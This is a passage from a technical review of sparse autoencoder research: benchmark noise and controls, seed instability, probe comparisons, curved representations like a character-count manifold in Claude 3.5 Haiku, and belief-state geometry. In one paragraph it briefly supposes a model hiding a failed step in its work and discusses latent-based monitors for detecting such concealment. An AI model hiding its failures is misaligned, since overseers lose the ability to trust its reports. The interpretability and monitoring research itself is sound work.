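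*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) includes two controls that help separate these effects. The first is a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with its decoder shuffled, so that every latent fires as before but has another latent's direction. The second has random weights throughout and a threshold that makes it fire about as often as the original SAE.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
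|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretability, so neither score measures whether the latents' directions are right. For these two tests, the frozen encoder is the fairest null control of the three baselines, and it did worse than the headline figures suggest. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

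Causal editing depends on the directions, and at this layer it easily separates a trained SAE from a random one, so the soft-frozen SAE's success probably depends on what that SAE learned. The result is still a problem for anyone who uses the score to certify directions, because the score did not fall even though the soft-frozen directions are too restricted to match most features closely.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines alongside it, use several seeds, and compare the SAE with the baselines separately on each metric. Adding a completely random SAE would also be useful, because it shows what an SAE scores without any training.

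### Testing the metrics three ways

Chanin, one of the two developers of SynthSAEBench, audited six of SAEBench's quality tests in the same paper. Researchers had already used SAEBench to choose between types of SAE for some time before this audit, whereas the biologists tested their trajectory metrics before relying on them.

In the first test, Chanin scored one SAE five times and changed only the random seed of the evaluation. If a score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2·s. Because s is itself an estimate from five runs, a difference has to exceed about

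2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

to be significant at the 5 percent level. For interpretability, s was 0.004, so the smallest reliable difference was about 0.016. That test used 1,000 latents. In another run with 200 latents, the number that Korznikov and colleagues used, s was about 0.01, so their gap of 0.03 between single runs could be noise.

Two tests were much noisier. *Targeted probe perturbation* starts with classifiers for related classes, such as several professions, and switches off the latents that matter most for one of them. If the SAE is good, this should damage that classifier but not the others. When the test switched off 50 latents, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, so it may use gender to predict profession. The test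 switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Its smallest reliable difference was 0.031 with ten latents switched off and 0.086 with 500.

In the second test, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Both noisy metrics fell as training went on when 500 latents were removed. Spurious correlation removal also fell on two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of ten latents removed.

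A score that falls with more training doesn't prove that the metric is bad, because latents can get worse while reconstruction improves. For example, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found significantly more feature absorption in standard SAEs trained on 500 million tokens than in ones trained on 5 million. A test sensitive to absorption should therefore give the SAEs trained on more tokens a lower score.

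Chanin also trained four very similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, the best version was different for each seed. A researcher who trained each version once would have picked the best one mostly by luck.

The third test is the most convincing because it compares scores with known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the simulated activations of SynthSAEBench and adapted three SAEBench tests to them. Chanin also tested an oracle with exactly the right directions and coefficients for the 4,096 most common features. On spurious correlation removal, at the standard setting, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

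One possible reason is that the test removes ten latents from every SAE. A perfect SAE needs only one latent for a spurious feature, so the other nine removals may destroy information that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents would lose less. This would also explain why the score became a worse guide when the test removed more latents. The score's rank correlation with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true ones was 0.65 with ten removals and −0.64 with 500.

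For targeted probe perturbation, the correlation at the standard setting was about zero. For probing, the correlations were higher, between 0.49 and 0.76 for single features, depending on how many latents the classifier used. But near the top of the scale, probing accuracy barely distinguishes one SAE from another. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE was over 99 percent accurate, although their average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check the interpretability and causal editing tests this way because they need real language.

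The most reliable of the six tests was sae-probes, a newer version of probing that covers 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation. Its smallest reliable difference was below 0.01, and apart from reconstruction, it was the best at distinguishing SAEs during training. But shuffling the decoder did not lower the score on this test either. The test can rank encoders more precisely than the older version, but it cannot show that a latent's direction belongs to the concept.

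### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE recovers features that are really in the model, training it again should recover many of the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

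By this rule, SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of them. SAEs with about 33,000 latents for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Larger SAEs shared fewer latents, and SAEs trained for longer shared more. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which may explain why earlier studies of small SAEs reported that over 90 percent of latents recur. Paulo and Belrose describe TopK as the state of the art, so choosing a type by its benchmark results may mean choosing a less stable one.

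Many of the unshared latents look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a test of how well it predicted the latent's activity. Its closest match in the other SAE had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 and fired on something unrelated. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description did not guarantee that a latent would appear again.

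This has at least two possible explanations. A language model may represent far more features than an SAE has latents, so each run finds a different selection. Alternatively, several features may occupy a small subspace that each run divides up differently, as with the truth and tone variables that a rotation could blend. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues supports the second explanation. It found that unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in subspaces that recurred between seeds. In that case, a claim about the subspace might hold after retraining even though a claim about one latent would not. If the first explanation is right, an unshared latent may be a valid feature that other runs missed.

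SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Another team had found matching latents in SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably accounts for some of the agreement. Trajectory methods that reset to the same seed on every run had the same flaw.

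More data makes SAEs more reproducible, but ordinary metrics barely show the improvement. In their October 2026 paper on data volume, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule. The table shows the share of latents that matched for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training tokens | Standard type (L1 penalty) | BatchTopK |
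|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared almost no latents with the reference. Yet swapping its reconstructions into the language model harmed predictions only slightly more than using the reference's, and its probing scores were not significantly different. Two SAEs can therefore perform similarly on these tests even though a researcher would have almost entirely different latents to interpret in each.

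These figures may overstate how similar independently trained SAEs would be. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries. With tens of thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same weights.

The paper also proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents if four conditions hold. The training objective must be the same, there must be enough data to estimate it accurately, training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. Collecting more text helps mainly with the second condition. The fourth condition is identifiability, which nobody has established for SAEs on a real language model.

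### Probes trained with labels do better

When labels exist, researchers can compare an SAE directly with methods that use them. Chanin summarises three such comparisons from 2025, all unfavourable to SAEs:

- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that classifiers trained on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations. This was true when labels were scarce, when some were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data.
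- Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering a model's output towards a concept. SAEs did worse than simply asking for the concept in the prompt. They also did worse than adding a difference in means, the average activation for text with the concept minus the average for text without it.
- Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a probing task relevant to safety, and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

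The first study tested SAEs under the conditions where they have the best chance of helping. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents contain no information that the activation lacks. With unlimited labels, the best possible classifier on the activations would therefore be at least as good as the best one on the latents. An SAE could still help if it organised the information so that a classifier needed fewer labels or was less easily misled. The study tested for this advantage and did not find it.

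These results make an SAE a poor choice for a monitor whose target is already known. If a developer wants to detect requests for help with weapons and has labelled examples, a probe trained on those examples is simpler and will probably work better. The results do not show that the latents are wrong, because an SAE might have a good latent for a concept and still lose to a classifier trained specifically for that concept.

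### Looking for concepts that nobody has labelled

The main defence of SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody had thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this defence in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. The comparisons with labelled probes don't test this ability.

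*BehaviorBox* (2025), for example, trains an SAE to find specific kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. The inputs combine a representation of each word in its context with the probabilities that the language models gave it. The aim is to find differences that researchers did not suspect. They could write a probe for one they already suspected, such as a difference between news and poetry.

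This is a reasonable defence. It treats a latent as a hypothesis, so it doesn't matter much if another seed would have missed it, as long as someone then tests the hypothesis on data that played no part in the discovery. The test is straightforward for a difference between two models. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to suspect that one model is worse at predicting words after a semicolon in legal text. The researcher can collect new legal text, find the semicolons without using the SAE, and measure both models again. The result is a gold standard in the biologists' sense because it doesn't depend on the latent.

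Fresh data is essential because an SAE has so many latents to choose from. If a researcher tests 16,384 latents for a difference between two groups of text at the 5 percent level, about 820 will pass even if there is no difference. Choosing the most striking of them and testing it on the same text would repeat the mistake of ordering cells by their gene expression and then testing whether those genes change along that order.

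Showing that the *model* represents a variable takes more than a description that holds on new text, because such a description could come from the text alone. Latents from the random networks also had accurate descriptions. Running the same search on a randomised copy of the model would show which discoveries don't depend on training. For those that do, a researcher would still have to separate the proposed variable from others that usually accompany it, then change the activation and check whether the model behaves as predicted.

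SAEs should also be compared fairly with other ways of generating hypotheses, such as clustering the activations or asking a language model to read the texts and propose differences. A useful comparison would give each method the same budget and count how many of its hypotheses pass an independent test. Counting interpretable latents would not be enough, since even a partly random SAE can produce many of them.

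A confirmed discovery could be valuable for alignment even if the SAE finds nothing else. Suppose a latent seems to fire when a model hides a failed step in its work. Investigators could check the latent against logs of what the model did and, if the two match, use the logs as labels to train a better detector. But finding no such latent would not be reassuring, because SAEs do not provide the complete list of features that some researchers have hoped could show that a model will never lie. Across nine runs on a small model, each found thousands of latents that the other eight missed.

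## Curved representations of a known variable

Sparse autoencoders are designed to find variables that lie along single directions, but a quantity with many ordered values may lie along a curve instead. In two cases, researchers could calculate the correct value of such a variable for every token: the number of characters so far in a line of text, and the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a simulated process. Both analyses used these known values, so neither is a fully label-free discovery, but they show how much researchers can check about a curve when they know which variable it represents.

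### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will end, a language model needs the number of characters since the last line break, the usual width, and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability.

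The activations represent the character count along a curve, even though a linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The team averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran principal component analysis on the 150 averages. Six components held 95 percent of the variance, and on the first three the averages formed a twisting curve, rather like a helix.

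The team found the curve through a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its features responded to the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and features for higher counts covered wider ranges. At most counts, two features were active, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. The ten features *tile* the curve and together reconstruct it closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. No single feature represented the count. When the researchers read the text that activated such features, they found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by testing them on text with known counts.

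### How attention heads find the end of the line

An attention head compares a vector computed from the current token with vectors computed from earlier tokens, and copies information from the earlier tokens that match best. In Haiku, the current token's activation carries the count so far, and the activation at the last line break carries the width of the line before it. Heads that the paper calls boundary heads compare the two.

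A circle shows why a curve helps. Suppose that a count of i sits at an angle of 2i degrees and a width of k at 2k degrees. If a head rotates the counts by 10 degrees, the match between them is

cos(2k − 2i − 10°),

which is highest when k − i = 5. The head then responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak near the end of the line.

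Haiku's curves are more complicated than a circle, but its boundary heads transform them in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues found that a boundary head raised the cosine similarity between a count and its best-matching width from at most about 0.25 to about 1, and paired each count with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no structure. A single boundary head would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, so Haiku combines several with different offsets. Later in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

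The earlier heads that build the count also help show that Haiku is counting characters rather than tokens. Both counts rise together after a line break, so a probe for one would partly predict the other. But these heads start with roughly the number of tokens times an average length of four characters, then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Counting only tokens would not require this adjustment.

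### Three interventions on the count

The first intervention removed the count's subspace from one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, and changed little otherwise. The control removed a random subspace of the same size.

The second experiment changed Haiku's internal character count without changing the text. In a passage with 50-character lines, the current line already had 42 characters, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

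For the third, the researchers looked for text that would interfere with the counting heads. Records of code changes use "@@" as a delimiter, and some of the heads attend to it as well as to line breaks. Haiku had given the line break in the aluminum passage a probability of 0.79, and inserting "@@" disrupted that prediction. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly from programming, had a much larger effect. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from line breaks also tended to lower the probability more. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers predicted from the heads' behaviour what kind of text would cause errors.

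### Replications in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing and the component analysis on several families of open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives results for the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
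| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

Most of these models had a smooth, ordered curve, but the best layer was never one of the first two, where Haiku had it. Three components usually captured as much of the variance as six did in Haiku. Size did not explain which models could do the task. GPT-2 XL predicted 20 percent of the line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64 percent. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to training data. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so these results show where the count can be read but not where a model uses it.

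Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three main components at layer 5 sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then fine-tuned the model in two ways, once on correct line breaks and once only to make its layer-5 activations fit an ideal helix.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
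|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, so the geometry is clearly related to the task. But a better helix does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement. The model trained on line breaks had the lowest error, although its helix had barely changed. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either fine-tuned model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. The three dimensions are therefore necessary for good performance, but improving the curve within them is not enough.

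Results from Gemma 3 4B contradict the Haiku results more directly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a clear spiral at layers 18 to 22, which fits T-Tech's best layer of 18. Yet the count's subspace had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the averages looked more like a line squashed at one end. In this model, choosing the layer with the clearest curve would miss the layers where intervention has the largest effect.

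Language models do not always represent other ordered variables as a curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. They found single curves when the model could work out the value from the identities of nearby tokens. When the task required combining information from distant positions or extracting meaning, the representations had higher-dimensional or incoherent shapes.

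### Arches and waves from principal component analysis

A curve on a plot of principal components is weak evidence by itself, because almost any gradual change produces one. Suppose that a variable takes five values, and that each step from one value to the next moves the average activation by one unit in a new perpendicular direction:

(0,0,0,0), (1,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0), (1,1,1,0), (1,1,1,1).

There is no circle or helix in this rule. The squared distance between two points is simply the number of steps between them. Principal component analysis nevertheless gives these coordinates:

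| Value | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.44 | −0.23 |

The first component rises steadily, the second makes an arch, and the third makes a wave. With n values, the coordinate of value i on component m is proportional to

cos(πm(i − ½)/n),

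so every further component is a faster wave. The early ones also hold most of the variance. With 150 values, the first three hold about 83 percent and the first six about 91 percent, and a smoother path would give higher figures. Haiku's 95 percent in six components is therefore not much evidence of a special shape. T-Tech's results point the same way, since Gemma 3 4B has the highest share of variance in three components but the second-lowest probe accuracy.

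Researchers in other fields have mistaken such waves for discoveries. Geneticists mapped the principal components of human genetic variation and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting Principal Component Analyses of Spatial Population Genetic Variation*, showed that similar patterns arise whenever nearby populations resemble each other more than distant ones, even without any particular migration. In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) described the same problem in *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis*. Recordings that change smoothly can have oscillating principal components even when nothing in them oscillates. Ordinary cross-validation does not reveal the mistake, because the held-out data are just as smooth.

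T-Tech found that the curve in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 rotated with a fitted period of about 155 characters, close to the maximum line length of 150. This period might come from the analysis, because the waves in the example also stretch to fit the range of the data, with the second component completing one full cycle whether there are five values or 150. T-Tech tested only one width. Repeating the test with 100-character lines would help identify the source, since a period that belonged to the model should stay near 155.

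The evidence for a real ripple in Haiku is better. Each count's average activation has positive similarity to those of nearby counts, negative similarity to those of counts further away, and positive similarity again to those further still. The features' directions show the same pattern, and neither comparison requires a plot of components. By contrast, similarity in the five-point example, measured from the average, falls steadily with distance.

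Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripple as the natural result of packing many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. The boundary heads give further evidence about the shape, because a head can slide the whole curve along itself with one linear transformation, which would be impossible for most twisting curves in so few dimensions.

### Belief states with a known answer

In the second case, a theory predicts the geometry in advance. A hidden Markov process moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can calculate a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next token of such processes, then looked for the belief states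 in the activations.

Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states (1, 2 and 3) and three tokens (A, B and C). At each step, the process stays in its state with 90 percent probability and moves to each of the other two with 5 percent probability. It then emits the token that matches its state (A for 1, B for 2, C for 3) 85 percent of the time, and each of the other two tokens 7.5 percent of the time.

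An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one third. After a first token A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the update takes two steps:

1. **Allow for movement.** State 1 now has a probability of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.075 + 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.7725. The other two have 0.1138 each.
2. **Weigh the evidence.** Multiplying by each state's chance of emitting B gives 0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.0579, 0.1138 × 0.85 = 0.0967 and 0.1138 × 0.075 = 0.0085. These add up to 0.1632, and dividing by that total gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

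The observer now favours state 2 but has not ruled out state 1.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating this with three possible tokens gives copies within copies, so the reachable belief states form a fractal. The theory therefore predicts a detailed pattern with gaps in known places, which is much harder to match by accident than an arch.

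The transformer had four layers and 64-dimensional activations. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map its final-layer activations to the correct belief states. The mapped points formed the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. Fitting the regression on 20 percent of the data and testing it on the rest gave a similar error. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from unrelated activations. The pattern sharpened gradually during training.

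Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. If the belief in state 1 is q, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659q. The belief states and the next-token probabilities are therefore linear functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot show which of them the network represents.

In the team's other process, different belief states can give the same next-token prediction. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. If an observer knows that the last token was the first of a group, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the last token was. But the observer's belief state depends on that token, because the third bit will equal the second after a 0 and be its opposite after a 1.

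Here the distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. The network had kept information useful only for predicting later tokens. However, no single layer contained the full geometry, so the regression succeeded only when it used all the layers together. The experiments also did not test whether the network uses the belief states to make its predictions.

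### Belief states in larger language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models not trained on these processes. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters from one of 40 processes, 30 of them new. Late in the prompt, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while scores for shuffled or random belief states were extremely low.

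In a stricter control, the team generated strings in which each letter depended on at most the one before it, then tried to read the original process's belief states from the resulting activations. The probes did surprisingly well for three of the four families of process, so much of a high R² can come from recent letters rather than from tracking the hidden state. Activations from the true process still did better in most cases, and the size of the advantage roughly followed the theory's predictions. In two families, the activations also predicted the belief states better than the correct next-token probabilities could.

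Balcells and colleagues then changed the belief state at the last ten positions. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief state, especially when the change was made in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. But each belief state contains a next-token prediction, which might have caused the shift. Changes that did not alter this prediction still persisted into later layers, but the researchers do not know whether they affect predictions beyond the next token. They also chose processes with low randomness and distinctive geometry. A wider selection included some processes with no advantage over the short-memory strings.

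Strings of letters are very unlike ordinary prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text that is closer to it, and distinguishes the geometry of belief states from the arrangement of the variable's own values. Haiku's character curve is of the second kind, and evidence for one kind of geometry does not automatically support the other.

### Order, spacing and use

When researchers know the variable, they can check whether new activations fall in the right order along a curve. This is a modest test, since the five-point example would pass it. They can also check spacing if they measure it in the original activations. Every step in the example has the same length, but when projected onto the first principal component, the steps at the ends are only about 60 percent as long as those in the middle.

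Interventions can test the shape of a representation, because a straight path and a curved one pass through different activations. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions came to match the distribution, and its activations for different means lay on a curve. The researchers then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Pushing the activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time the mean reached 500. Following the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target. Removing a subspace cannot test shape, because it erases every shape in that subspace.

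None of these tests shows that a label-free method would have found the variable. Gurnee and colleagues used the known counts to average the activations, select the ten features and train the probes, and Shai and colleagues fitted their regression to the correct belief states. Sparse features gave the Haiku team its first clues, after an earlier attempt using only probes and interventions had made little progress, partly because it probed for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of line position and line width. But people still had to recognise that the features formed a family and guess what it represented, and they could confirm the guess by counting characters. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, has begun searching for belief-state shapes in a model trained on ordinary text, where nobody has a list of correct values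 to check them against.

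## Finding curved representations when the variable is unknown

The Haiku team averaged the activations for each character count, but researchers cannot do this when they don't know what varies along a curve. They have to find out which tokens belong to the curve, which directions it occupies and where each token lies on it, and then guess what a token's position means. Most attempts so far start from SAE latents, so they depend on how an SAE represents a curve.

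### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. For a ring that lies in a plane, they are:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents spans the plane. The same latents are active all the way round, and their strengths give the position.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers one arc of the ring and rarely fires together with the others.
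- **Dilution.** Many latents cover overlapping arcs. Several fire at each point, and no small group can reconstruct the ring.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*, which is also how ten features covered Haiku's character-count curve.

Capture conflicts with the way most SAEs work. Their coefficients cannot be negative, so two latents at right angles reach only a quarter of a ring centred on the origin. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reach the whole ring, but a sparse code needs only two at any point, so the active pair changes around the ring. The paper's theorem on capture assumes an idealised encoder that can use negative coefficients. It also requires every pair of directions in the dictionary to have a cosine below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For a ring the limit is 1/3, and latents covering neighbouring arcs would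 easily exceed it.

The team first tested these ideas on simulated activations with 128 dimensions. They built 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. Compact capture was best with about four active latents, and more led to dilution. Even the best setting cannot have captured everything, because the average manifold occupied between two and three dimensions, so the four in each activation would need about ten active latents.

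Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. None captured a manifold compactly. Reconstruction of each manifold kept improving as the researchers added latents, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. For the days of the week, individual latents responded to particular days. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and so fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone reading the text that activates one of these latents would have little reason to suspect that it was part of a curved representation.

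Tiling could also explain why SAEs trained with different seeds share so few latents, since each SAE might divide the same curve in different places. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the latents' directions matched poorly, but the SAEs arranged the inputs on a given manifold in very similar ways. This similarity is weaker support than it seems, because any SAE that reconstructs a curve accurately must preserve its shape, whatever its latents are.

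### Grouping latents by when they fire

If a curve is spread over many latents, a label-free search has to work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence one another. The method has four steps:

1. **Reduce each latent to on or off.** For each token, sᵢ is +1 if latent i fires and −1 if it does not.
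2. **Fit the model.** The probability of a pattern s is proportional to exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), where the first sum covers each pair of latents once. The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i fires in general, and the *coupling* Jᵢⱼ reflects how latents i and j affect each other's chances.
3. **Find groups.** A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks, called Louvain, groups latents that have strong couplings, whether positive or negative.
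4. **Check each group.** If the group represents a manifold, a few principal components should hold most of the variance in its coefficients.

Under this model, the log odds that latent i fires, given the state of all the others, are 2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ). Switching latent j on changes sⱼ from −1 to +1, which adds 4Jᵢⱼ to the log odds. A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor. Calculating the probability of a whole pattern would require summing over every possible pattern, so the team fitted the model by predicting each latent from the others.

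Couplings can separate direct from indirect relationships. Suppose latent A overlaps with B on a curve and B overlaps with C. A and C may be correlated, but their coupling is zero if B explains the whole correlation. The sign of the couplings also distinguishes latents that capture a manifold, which fire together and have positive couplings, from latents that shatter it, which exclude one another and have negative couplings.

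The method can remove an indirect relationship only if that relationship passes through another latent. If two concepts occur together because of a topic that has no latent, they may still have a strong coupling. Unordered categories are another problem. A passage is usually in only one language, so latents for French, German and Polish would exclude one another, as latents for the arcs of a shattered ring do.

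To compare the Ising model with simpler measures, Bhalla and colleagues used labels to choose the three best latents for each of three manifolds: colours, days of the week and temperature. They then calculated five similarity measures for every pair of the nine latents.

| Measure | What it compares | Separated the three manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| Ising coupling | Firing, given all the other latents | Clearly |
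| Conditional co-activation | How often one latent fires when the other does | Clearly |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint firing relative to chance | Less clearly |
| Pearson correlation | Strength of activation | No |
| Cosine similarity | Direction | No |

Cosine similarity's failure is a useful warning, because earlier searches had grouped latents by direction. But the evidence for the Ising model is thin. The team judged the measures by looking at plots, without a recovery score, and they sorted nine preselected latents, which is far easier than finding them among tens of thousands. Conditional co-activation, which takes one line of arithmetic, also did about as well as the Ising model.

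The team then ran the full method on an SAE with 32,768 latents and found distinct groups for colours, temperature and political bias. They did not report recovering days of the week, the third manifold in the comparison. They also found a group that seems to track how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is, but this is still a hypothesis because nobody has tested it on independently labelled text. Nor did the team run the method on data without manifolds to see how many groups it would return. They describe grouping latents after training as an unreliable workaround.

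### Thirteen candidates and three null clusters

Levinson looked for a more specific shape in Gemma 2 9B, either a triangle of belief states for three hidden states or a tetrahedron for four. A point's *mixture coordinates* are the proportions in which the corners combine to give that point.

Levinson first divided an SAE's 16,384 latents into 512 or 768 clusters, so that the directions in each cluster lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. Levinson then fitted each cluster with AANet, a network that describes every activation as a mixture of a few extreme points, and kept the clusters that three or four extreme points fitted well. This left 13 candidates with 4 to 26 latents each. In an earlier trial on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once, the method had recovered all five, with an R² between 0.31 and 0.89 at the best of many settings.

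A triangle can also be a *tiling artefact*, where latents that respond to different kinds of text span a triangular region even though the model never represents a mixture of those kinds. Levinson reasoned that the best single latent should then predict the next token as well as the mixture coordinates do, and made this comparison the main test.

The study also needed a null control. When researchers know the correct belief states, they can shuffle them among the inputs, as in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). Levinson had no labels to shuffle, so the control instead sorted the latents at random into clusters with the same distribution of sizes as the real ones. Three of these null clusters passed the geometric screening, and Levinson put them through the same tests as the 13 candidates.

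| Test | Candidates that passed | Null clusters that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictions differ more between corners than within them | 13 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
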